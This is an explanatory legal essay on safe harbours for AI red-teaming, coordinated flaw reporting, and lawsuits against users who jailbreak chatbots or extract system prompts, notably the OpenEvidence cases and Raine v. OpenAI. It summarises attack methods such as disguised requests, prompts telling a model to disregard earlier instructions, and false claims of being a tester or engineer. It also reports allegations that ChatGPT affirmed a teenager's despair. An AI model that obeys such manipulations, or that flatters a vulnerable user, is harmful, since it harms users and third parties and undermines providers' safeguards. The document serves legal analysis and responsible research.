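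HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. In its guide for customers, HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice, though the guide names nobody to settle the dispute.

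HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the AI safe harbour badge and still list jailbreaks as out of scope. A tester therefore has to read both the safe harbour terms and the scope.

Even a protected researcher may not know whom to tell. Mindgard's image prompt worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, and a report to OpenAI alone would not have helped Grok's users. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a standard report and a central body that would pass it to every affected company. They also want researchers to be able to report anonymously. Anonymity matters because people who report a jailbreak usually have to admit that they carried it out.

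The reporting system now exists as a demonstration called FLARE-AI. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and produces one report for all the organisations. But at its launch in July it delivered reports directly to only a few organisations, and it can't give anyone permission to test.

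### The attacker's excuse

A provider has good reason to hesitate over a public safe harbour, because every attacker it catches could claim to be a researcher. The spies who used Claude in 2025 told the model that they were testing defences, and they would probably have told a reviewer the same. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with protecting accounts.

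They reply that protection would depend on what the person did. Someone who never reported the flaw, or who used the answer to hurt people, would lose it. This works well for the legal promise, because a provider gives up little by agreeing not to sue honest researchers. It can still sue anyone who breaks the conditions, and it can keep blocking prompts in the meantime. Testers want the classifiers on anyway, since they are testing them.

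Protecting the account is riskier because an attacker who keeps access while a reviewer considers his excuse can keep trying. Even if the reviewer later finds bad faith, the attacker will still have any answers he has already received. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues also suggest that researchers register before testing.

Suppose a provider flags 1,000 people for serious jailbreak attempts, and 20 of them are researchers. If all 1,000 claim to be researchers, the chance that any one of them is telling the truth is still 2%. If all 20 researchers had registered beforehand but only 5% of the others had, 20 of the 69 registered people, or 29%, would be researchers. That justifies a closer look before banning someone who registered, but not much trust in their claim.

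Review by an independent body could raise the figure further. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or nonprofits approve researchers, who would use access keys that the provider can trace to the institution. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. If this let through only five of the attackers and ten of the researchers in the example, two-thirds of the approved people would be honest. The other ten researchers would lose their protection, perhaps because they have no university to vouch for them. A provider could also pick only friendly institutions, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. As an alternative, they propose a transparent appeals process for suspended users, ideally with independent review. This would suit people who can't get approval in advance.

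Registering with the provider also shows it which accounts belong to testers, so it could give them stricter safeguards than its customers get. And a newspaper gathering evidence for a lawsuit won't want to announce its plans. An independent body could solve both problems by keeping the list and confirming a registration only after the provider had flagged the account.

Limits on publication address a different risk, that attackers will use what an honest researcher publishes. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, includes how easily an attacker could obtain the technique as one of its four measures, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its grade. The other measures are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on and how little effort it takes to use. A provider could use such a scale to decide how long researchers should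 be asked to wait before publishing, with a long delay for a serious jailbreak and no delay for one that only makes a chatbot swear.

Researchers have to be able to publish eventually, or the provider can bury their findings. Under a 90-day rule, Mindgard could have published the details of its May report to OpenAI in August, even without a proper reply. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty can't disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. That restriction is defensible for jailbreaks involving biological weapons, but it would be a poor model for ordinary safety research, because customers would learn only about the failures the provider chose to reveal.

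### Questions to settle before testing

A tester should have written answers to these questions before she sends the first prompt, and a provider's policy should supply them.

- Which products and which kinds of failure may she test? Permission to look for biology jailbreaks doesn't cover advice on self-harm.
- Which account should she use, and will the people who enforce the rules know about it? A separate test version of the model, like the one in Anthropic's bounty, avoids most confusion.
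- Does the promise protect her account as well as keep her out of court? GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, gives participants in its bounty a limited exemption from its site policies.
- Who decides whether she acted in good faith, and who hears her appeal if the provider decides that she didn't?
- How far may she go once a jailbreak works? Anthropic's general bounty tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists. A tester with one dangerous answer seldom needs fifty.
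- What should she do with material that is illegal to possess? FLARE-AI refuses to accept child sexual abuse images and sends people to the authorities instead.
- When may she publish, and does the waiting period run even if the provider never replies?
- What happens if the rules change while she is working? Anthropic's general bounty keeps the old policy for flaws that researchers disclosed before a change, but that doesn't help someone who is still testing. A provider could fix the rules for each project on the day it starts.

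## Taking a user to court

Suing a user takes longer and costs more than closing an account, but a court can award damages, forbid further attempts, and make a competitor destroy whatever it took, none of which a provider can achieve alone. These remedies are of little use against a user who got a chatbot to swear, since he has caused no loss. A lawsuit makes more sense against a rival company or an organised group.

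In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) noted that no model developer had yet tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction, although some had suspended accounts. Within months, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, asked a court for both damages and an injunction.

### A 15-minute chat

OpenEvidence gives verified health professionals free, unlimited use of its best model, while the general public gets two questions a week and a weaker version. In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and its co-founder Louis Mullie.

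OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered using a real Florida medical professional's National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to health workers. On 9 November 2024, he allegedly sent dozens of prompts meant to extract the chatbot's system prompt. Some asked for it openly. Others put the request after a question about a drug, told the model to disregard earlier instructions, or referred to its instructions as if they were medicine.

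OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that any of this had worked. Lawyers use that phrase for something a client suspects but can't yet prove. The company still asked the court to order the destruction of every Pathway product that contained or derived from its secrets, and to let it inspect Pathway's source code and internal messages.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the same events as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot repeatedly answered that the question was outside its scope. Mullie is licensed as a doctor in Canada, where doctors have no such identifier, and he gave his real name and email address. Pathway called the number he entered "non-valid" and said that OpenEvidence's own staff had used placeholder numbers to try Pathway's product. Several of the legal claims depend more on whether Mullie used a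 real person's identity or made up a number to fill in a required field than on anything he typed afterwards.

### Breach of contract

In Massachusetts, a company suing a user for breach of contract has to show that there was an agreement, that each side gave something of value, that the company was ready to do its part, that the user broke the agreement, and that the company suffered harm as a result. A manipulative prompt may count as a breach. Providers are more likely to have trouble proving that there was an agreement and that they were harmed.

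A user who ticks a box accepting the terms has usually made a contract. Courts often refuse to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are meant to bind anyone who merely uses a website, because the visitor may never have seen them. Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence's terms were browsewrap, since people without an account could use the chatbot without being asked to agree to them. That argument is good for an anonymous visitor but weaker for Mullie, who had registered, although much still depends on what he saw on the registration page. A provider that might sue should therefore record which version of the terms each user accepted, and how.

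OpenEvidence relied on several of its terms, including bans on impersonating others, on giving false registration details and on any attempt to circumvent a "protective technological measure". The ban on false details is the easiest to apply, because a court only has to decide whether the number was Mullie's. The ban on circumvention is harder, because the court has to decide whether training a model not to reveal its instructions counts as a technological measure. But that ban also covers attempts, which helps a company that can't prove the attempt succeeded.

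Loss is harder to prove. Suppose a jailbreak uses five cents' worth of computing, and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends eight hours investigating it. The provider has lost about $800, but the user will argue that checking for misuse is part of running a chatbot. Harm to the provider's reputation could be much larger, but it is hard to trace to one conversation. Pathway Medical argued that an inaccurate registration and a chat that "went nowhere" had harmed nobody.

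Many US states let a court award a token sum, such as a dollar, for a breach that caused no loss. The award establishes that the user committed a breach, but it doesn't cover the provider's legal fees. An injunction is more useful, though the provider normally has to show that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, and the user can point out that the provider is free to close the account.

In the US, federal copyright law can override (preempt) even a valid contract claim. Congress wanted one national system of copyright, so a state-law claim fails if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York applied this test to a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by using Ziff Davis's articles. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025)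 explains that the claim met both conditions, because it concerned literary works and US courts have generally treated unjust enrichment as protecting rights equivalent to copyright.

A federal court in California reached a different result when Reddit sued Anthropic for taking Reddit users' posts to train models. It held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract or unjust enrichment claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. The law firm attributes the result largely to Reddit's user agreements and technical safeguards.

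Both cases were about copying text. A ban on jailbreaking is further from copyright, because a user who has promised not to manipulate a safeguard breaks that promise whether or not anyone copies the answer. Preemption is a much greater risk for a provider's clause against distillation, which bans using a chatbot's answers to train a rival model and so restricts what people do with text they already have.

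### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to someone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorised access. It is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia searched a licence-plate database for money, which his department's rules forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it didn't matter. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can block access or only technology can.

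A user who logs in with their own account and words a prompt cleverly is authorized to use the system. Someone who pretends to be a nurse resembles the police sergeant in Van Buren v. United States, who had an improper purpose but used a system he was allowed to use. A provider's best reply is that permission to talk to the model does not include a right to see the system prompt. On this view, the model's refusal is a barrier to that part of the system, and the user's prompt breaks through it.

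The reply has two weaknesses. First, the user never reaches the file where the provider keeps the instructions, because the provider's own software has already given them to the model, which then repeats them. Second, a chatbot's answers vary, so treating the refusal as the gate would make the same message lawful or criminal depending on how the model responded. Courts tend to read the CFAA narrowly for this kind of reason, since any conduct that allows a civil claim may also be a crime.

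Albert, Penney and Kumar found in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violating the CFAA?* (2024) that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fits prompt attacks poorly, which leaves people who test models unsure whether they are breaking the law.

Pathway Medical made a simpler argument, that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites. It relied on *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a federal appeals court considered the case of a company that collected LinkedIn profiles anyone could view. The comparison is imperfect because OpenEvidence kept its best model for registered professionals. Pathway replied that Mullie could have typed the same prompts on the public version. That version allowed only two questions a week, however, so even 24 prompts would have taken him 12 weeks.

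Pathway also argued that Mullie had obtained nothing and that OpenEvidence had suffered no loss of the kind the statute requires. The first argument is doubtful because the statute covers "information" and doesn't require it to be secret, so an ordinary medical answer might count. The second is stronger. OpenEvidence claimed to have spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking the accounts, but in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court connected "loss" with technological harm such as corrupted files, and Mullie's prompts had damaged no files.

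The CFAA is more useful against people who come back after a ban. Pathway cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) because the court held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But the defendant in that case still lost, because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook wrote to tell it to stop. OpenEvidence sent Pathway such a letter on 19 December 2024 and alleged that Pathway tried to use the chatbot again afterwards. That allegation doesn't depend on how anyone worded a prompt. A provider considering a CFAA claim would be wise to close the account first and sue only if the user returns.

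The case is even clearer when users get in with stolen credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and used them to reach OpenAI's image generator through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It also alleged that they had resold the access, along with software that helped buyers get past the content filters. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

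Someone who uses a stolen key has no authorisation, even if the request itself is harmless. Microsoft could therefore bring a CFAA claim without asking the court to treat bypassing a filter as unauthorised access. It would have needed that argument if the group had sent the same prompts from accounts it had paid for. OpenEvidence's case falls between these two situations. If Mullie used a real doctor's identifier, he gained access with someone else's credentials, but if he made up a number, he gave a false answer on a form for a free service.

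### Section 1201 and the question of a lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It is attractive to claimants who can't prove a loss, because if they win they can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each prompt counted as a separate act, fifty prompts could cost a user between $10,000 and $125,000.

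A provider first needs a copyrighted work. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a user who gets a chatbot to state a dangerous dose has not accessed anyone's work. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's answers are mostly not copyrightable either. A system prompt is a better candidate because people write it, and a long one may be original enough to qualify. OpenEvidence claimed copyright in its source code, its other software and the chatbot's answers. A newspaper article that a chatbot recites is certainly a work, but it belongs to the newspaper.

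The provider then has to show that a safeguard controls access to the work. The Ziff Davis case concerned a very weak safeguard, the robots.txt files on the publisher's websites. These files list pages that automated programs should not collect, but a program that ignores them can still get the pages. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed two of the publisher's claims entirely and let three others continue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the publisher had failed to show that such instructions were a technological measure of the kind the DMCA protects.

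A chatbot's safeguards differ in how closely they resemble that file. A line in the system prompt telling the model to keep its instructions private is the most similar, because it is also a written request that software can ignore. A trained refusal does withhold something, but only until the user finds wording that gets past it. A classifier that cuts off an answer is the most like a lock. A provider would therefore have its best claim against someone who defeats a classifier to read the copyrighted text it guards, such as a long, original system prompt.

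Even then the user must have circumvented the measure. Pathway Medical cited rulings that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person had no permission to use it. It also cited a ruling that a measure doesn't control access if it blocks one route and leaves another open. Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must also be connected with copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit requires this, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, does not.

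Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain activities from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for permission to get past the safeguards of generative AI systems to study bias and other faults. The Office advised against an exemption, and the Librarian refused it. In a passage that Pathway Medical quotes, the Office found that section 1201 "does not inhibit" such research when it uses adversarial prompts or fine-tuning (further training of the model).

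The researchers thus didn't get the exemption, but they did get an official opinion that they mostly didn't need one. Pathway presented this as a finding that adversarial prompts are not circumvention, because a computer can't distinguish them from ordinary prompts. The quoted sentence is a little narrower, since it concerns only the research the applicants described. Courts may give the opinion weight, but it doesn't bind them, and it doesn't protect researchers from losing their accounts. Exemptions run for three years, so the next decision is due in October 2027.

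### Is a system prompt a trade secret?

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A defendant is liable for acquiring, using or disclosing the secret through improper means. These include theft and misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by examining it.

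OpenEvidence had evidence that it treated its system prompt as a secret. Only a few employees could see it, staff signed confidentiality agreements, and the company had trained the model to resist requests for it. But the company didn't disclose the text even under seal, which would have let the judge read it privately. Pathway Medical complained that OpenEvidence had instead described the prompt with metaphors such as "blueprint", "brain" and "crown jewel", and pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

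James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also doubted that much was at stake. He told Bloomberg Law (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025) that system prompts are "a really thin layer of instructions" for customising an existing model. That may be true of most prompts, but one that a medical company has spent two years refining could still be worth copying, and information doesn't have to be technically deep to be a trade secret.

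Troutman (2025) raises the harder question of whether details can still be secret if the model freely gives them out. Details that a chatbot gives to everyone who asks are no longer secret, but they may remain so if it normally refuses and a single user tricks it. Chatbots are inconsistent, sometimes closer to the first case and sometimes to the second. OWASP also advises developers not to rely on a system prompt staying hidden, which makes it harder to argue that training the model to refuse was a reasonable measure by itself.

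Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, compared the problem with a 1970 case about a chemical company's half-built plant. An appeals court held that photographing the plant from an aeroplane could be improper, at a time when aerial photography was expensive and few owners would have guarded against it. Today anyone can look at satellite pictures. Goldman expects that a court will eventually find that a model's developer has done enough, even if a clever person can still get round its defences.

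Asking the question may not be improper anyway. *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) compares a successful extraction to injecting someone with a truth drug so that they give up state secrets. But a chatbot's owner invites the public to type into it, which the comparison leaves out. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law thought that judges and juries might hesitate to treat a question as theft, but that using the allegedly stolen identifier could count as improper means. This is again a claim about how Mullie gained access, and it has little to do with how he worded his prompts.

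A provider that bans extraction in its terms may still not have a trade secret claim against a user who breaks them. Camilla Hrdy, who teaches law at Rutgers, thinks that adding a "no reverse engineering" clause to a product anyone can use doesn't make what it reveals a secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes it as an open question whether breaking such a promise makes reverse engineering improper.

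The amount taken can also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden discusses, the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although anyone could have asked for a single quote, the appeals court held that taking so many could still be improper, because no person could have done it by hand. That reasoning fits a company that collects a million chatbot answers to train a rival model much better than someone who spends 15 minutes asking for one text.

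Pathway's simplest defence was that Mullie had acquired nothing, and the Act provides no civil claim for a failed attempt. This defence is strong against a demand for damages, but a court can also forbid "threatened" misappropriation, a word OpenEvidence used in its complaint. Repeated attempts could therefore support an order to stop, even if none had worked.

### How the three suits ended

OpenEvidence brought two more cases in June 2025, against Doximity, a network for doctors, and Veracity-Health.

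| Defendant | Filed | Alleged conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | 26 February 2025, Massachusetts | Prompts to extract the system prompt | OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 |
| Doximity | 20 June 2025, Massachusetts | Prompts to extract the system prompt | Settled; reported in October 2026 |
| Veracity-Health | 26 June 2025, northern California | More than 600 questions, used to imitate the model | Settled; OpenEvidence told the court in October 2025 |

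The Pathway case ended because Doximity bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case without giving up its right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. The court therefore never ruled on Pathway's arguments for dismissal.

OpenEvidence's lawyer in the Doximity case, Stephen Broome, said that the law was not new, though the facts might be. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* quotes him as calling prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" against AI systems. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records that Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025 and accused OpenEvidence of using the courts "to stifle fair competition". Doximity argued that there was no secret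 to steal, since any member of the public could have asked the chatbot the same thing.

OpenEvidence didn't contest that point. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the company filed a new complaint that dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its breach-of-contract claims, which survived another motion to dismiss. The defendants also admitted that they had caused questions about a system prompt to be submitted to the chatbot. The two companies then settled, as Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

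That ruling on the contract claims is the closest any of the three cases came to a decision about prompt injection. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the alleged facts, if true, could amount to a breach, without deciding whether they are true or what damages would be owed. Steptoe reports no ruling on the CFAA claim and describes the trade-secret question as unresolved.

OpenEvidence may have dropped the trade-secret claim because its lawyers thought the claim would fail. It could also have had a commercial reason, since continuing would have meant describing its system prompt in enough detail for a judge to see what was special about it, and a competitor's lawyers would have read that description. A contract claim requires only the terms, the user's prompts and some evidence of harm.

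OpenEvidence accused Veracity of distillation, which means using a chatbot's answers to build a close imitation of its model. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition. Steptoe suggests that OpenEvidence left out a trade secrets claim because every user can see the chatbot's answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the two sides expected to agree on final settlement terms within 30 days.

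### Whether the terms are a mirage

Henderson and Lemley had predicted much of this difficulty. A copyright licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so it has little force if there is no copyright. They argue that companies probably don't own their models' answers, and they doubt that copyright covers the weights, which may be purely functional, like the steps of a procedure.

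Without a licence, the company has to rely on an ordinary contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If a jailbreaker posts a forbidden answer online, anyone else who finds it is free to use it. Some courts also won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley argue that the CFAA and the DMCA do little to make up for these limits.

Henderson and Lemley also think weak enforcement has benefits, because broad terms discourage honest research and let companies that trained on other people's text prevent others from doing the same to them. They acknowledge that providers would have fewer ways to stop real misuse, but they would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

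Henderson and Lemley's observation that nobody had sued was weaker evidence. They point out that people routinely used image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent, in breach of the licences, and that the developers never took them to court. They answer the objection about cost by noting that these are some of the largest companies in the world. But a company that can afford a $200,000 case still has no reason to bring one for $800 in damages from someone it may not be able to identify, so it might not sue even if the law were entirely on its side.

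The best reply to Henderson and Lemley's main argument is that a chatbot provider is selling a service. A company that lets people use its computers can set conditions without owning the chatbot's answers, just as a library can forbid shouting without owning the copyright in its books. Henderson and Lemley themselves describe access to computing as the clearest thing these companies sell. Their point about ownership is strongest for a model like Llama, whose licence restricts what people do with files on their own computers.

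Courts have given this reply some support. Contract claims survived early challenges in both the Reddit and Doximity cases. In an older case, LinkedIn had a setback under the CFAA because hiQ's collection of profiles was probably not hacking. But a trial judge found in November 2022 that the same conduct broke LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000.

That makes the terms matter to a business that copies another's product, but it doesn't help providers much against individuals. If the provider could find the parrot's owner, he would owe perhaps a dollar. For someone like him, the contract's practical effect is to let the provider close his account, an exception Henderson and Lemley had already noted.

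Even a weak claim can badly damage a small competitor. Pathway faced a demand to destroy its products and hand over its code because of a chat that may have revealed nothing. A defendant who expects to win still has to pay lawyers until the court rules. A richer provider can therefore use its terms to pressure a smaller competitor, whether or not a court would enforce them.

### The same prompts in England

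English law defines hacking differently. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they use a computer intending to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless someone entitled to control it has consented to access "of the kind in question".

In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this to an American Express employee who could view the customer accounts assigned to her but also looked at others. It held that permission to see some data does not extend to similar data on the same system. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against someone who extracts a system prompt, since the provider let the user ask questions but not read the instructions.

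The knowledge requirement would protect a curious customer who asks a shop's chatbot what rules it follows. It would protect Mullie less well if he did what OpenEvidence alleged, because people who disguise a request usually know that the honest version would fail. Jailbreaking a model to learn a poisonous dose fits the offence poorly because the user has permission to run the model. The model also generates the answer as new text, so it is hard to identify any stored data that the user wasn't allowed to access.

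The Act creates criminal offences but gives the victim no right to sue. An English provider would have to persuade the police to act, bring a private prosecution, or rely on contract and the law of confidence. It would have the same trouble proving a loss as in Massachusetts. But English courts are more willing than American courts to enforce a promise not to do something, often without proof that breaking it would cause much harm. A provider that wants an order to stop the user, rather than damages, may therefore do better in England, as long as its clause is clear and fair enough to bind a consumer.

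## Relying on the terms when someone has been harmed

When someone sues over a death, an injury or a fake sexual image, or when a regulator investigates, the provider can also defend itself by arguing that the user broke its terms. Whether that defence helps depends largely on who is suing and on what the provider should have expected its users to do.

### What a breach does for the provider

Suppose a homeowner's boiler keeps switching itself off, and he asks a chatbot how to override the safety cut-out. The chatbot refuses, so he falsely says he is a heating engineer and gets an answer. The boiler explodes, wrecks his kitchen and injures his neighbour, and both sue the chatbot's provider.

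His lie broke the ban on circumvention, but breaking a contract doesn't by itself stop someone from suing for negligence. The provider has to connect the breach to a rule of law or to another clause in its terms.

The most promising rule is comparative fault. A jury in California, as in most US states, can divide the blame by percentages and reduce the award by the injured person's share. If the homeowner lost $200,000 and the jury puts 60% of the fault on him, he recovers $80,000. The terms add little to this defence, because the lie and the ignored refusal would count against him even if he had never agreed to them. A California law in force since January 2026 makes the defence more important. It stops developers from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them argue that a person was at fault.

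Misuse can be a complete defence in California, but only if it was so extraordinary that the provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and if it was the sole cause of the harm. A provider that bans circumvention in its terms and trains its model to resist it will struggle to argue that circumvention was unforeseeable.

Providers also write clauses for cases where someone is harmed. SpaceXSI offers Grok "as is", disclaims responsibility for personal injury, and makes the user solely responsible for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". Taken literally, this requires consumers to supply safeguards for Grok even though they can't see the ones it has. Disclaimers like these work best against a customer who wants a refund for a poor answer, and are much weaker against one who has been injured. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's Supreme Court held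 that a car dealer couldn't use a disclaimer to escape strict liability, which holds a seller responsible for a defective product even if the seller took care.

SpaceXSI's $100 cap on damages doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A badly injured user therefore has a strong reason to argue that the company's safeguards fell far below ordinary care, and evidence that anyone could defeat them would support that argument.

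An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. SpaceXSI's users promise to cover claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service. If the neighbour won $500,000 from SpaceXSI, the company could demand the money from the homeowner, who probably doesn't have it. Indemnities are worth more when they come from business customers. SpaceXSI doesn't apply its indemnity to European consumers.

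### Neighbours and children

The neighbour never agreed to the terms, so neither the disclaimer nor the cap binds her. The homeowner's fault can still reduce what the provider owes her, whatever the terms say. In a California negligence case, each wrongdoer can be liable for all of the victim's financial losses but only for its own share of the rest, such as pain and grief. If the jury awards her $100,000 for medical bills and $900,000 for pain, and assigns 80% of the fault to the homeowner and 20% to the provider, the provider owes up to $100,000 plus 20% of $900,000, or $280,000.

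She could also argue that the chatbot was a defective product. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Both tests focus on the company's choices, and the first expressly includes foreseeable misuse.

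Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product". In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a different company's chatbot. Mondaq notes that the court left the product question open and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

Platforms can rely on their terms least when the user is a child. SpaceXSI accepts users aged 13 to 17 if a parent agrees to the terms, and holds that parent responsible for everything the child does there, though the parent may never have heard of the service. In California, minors can cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them.

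European law restricts these clauses further. A UK business can't use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and overrides contract terms that limit a company's liability to the injured person. Courts may still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

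### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI had technology to block dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

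The family's complaint also concerns how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, it alleges that the company built a constant, uncritical companion despite knowing that such features would endanger minors without guardrails. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family argues, under California's first test, that ChatGPT wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

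OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to PC Gamer, it attributed the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It said its policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI also relied on its ban on bypassing safety mitigations and its help-page instruction to check ChatGPT's answers independently. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months.

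The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, and that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work. According to The Decoder, the family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its flattery and safety. OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check which description fits the conversations better.

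Both sides accept that Adam got past some of the safeguards. They disagree about what follows from that.

OpenAI's best argument is its lawyers' claim that Adam repeatedly concealed his intentions. A model strict enough to refuse every disguised request would also refuse many honest ones. A jury could also decide that no design would have changed the outcome. OpenAI has said its defence will include "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health.

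The claim that his use was unforeseeable is harder to defend. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a blog post about people in crisis, in which it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and listed improvements it hoped to make. The post shows that OpenAI knew of the weakness by then, though it doesn't prove that the earlier design was defective. The family will want to know when OpenAI found out.

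Either side can use the 100 referrals. OpenAI can present them as warnings that Adam ignored. But they averaged about one every three days over nine months, so the family can answer that OpenAI's own software had repeatedly treated the conversations as a sign of danger. The company's other responses to those signals may matter more than the number of referrals.

A contract is also an odd way to deal with this risk, because the safeguard exists to protect people who are considering suicide, and the threat of losing an account is unlikely to influence them. In a 1999 English case, the police had failed to protect a prisoner they knew to be at risk of suicide, and argued that his own deliberate act had caused his death. The House of Lords rejected the argument because the police's duty was to prevent that act, but it halved the damages because he shared responsibility. The ruling doesn't bind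 a California court, and a provider has far less control over its users than the police have over a prisoner. But the case shows that a court can give weight to a person's choice without letting it excuse the defendant completely.

The defence also addresses only part of the case. If a jury finds that ChatGPT harmed Adam by fostering dependence or affirming his despair, it matters much less whether he got information by circumventing a refusal.

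In February 2026 a judge combined the case with eleven others against OpenAI for joint management, over the objections of Adam's father and one other claimant. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) paused all twelve until the court assigned a trial judge. In July, Swift reported that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

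In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The approval organises the litigation and doesn't decide whether the terms protect OpenAI. The families suing OpenAI over deaths were still pursuing their cases on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

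### When the user harms someone else

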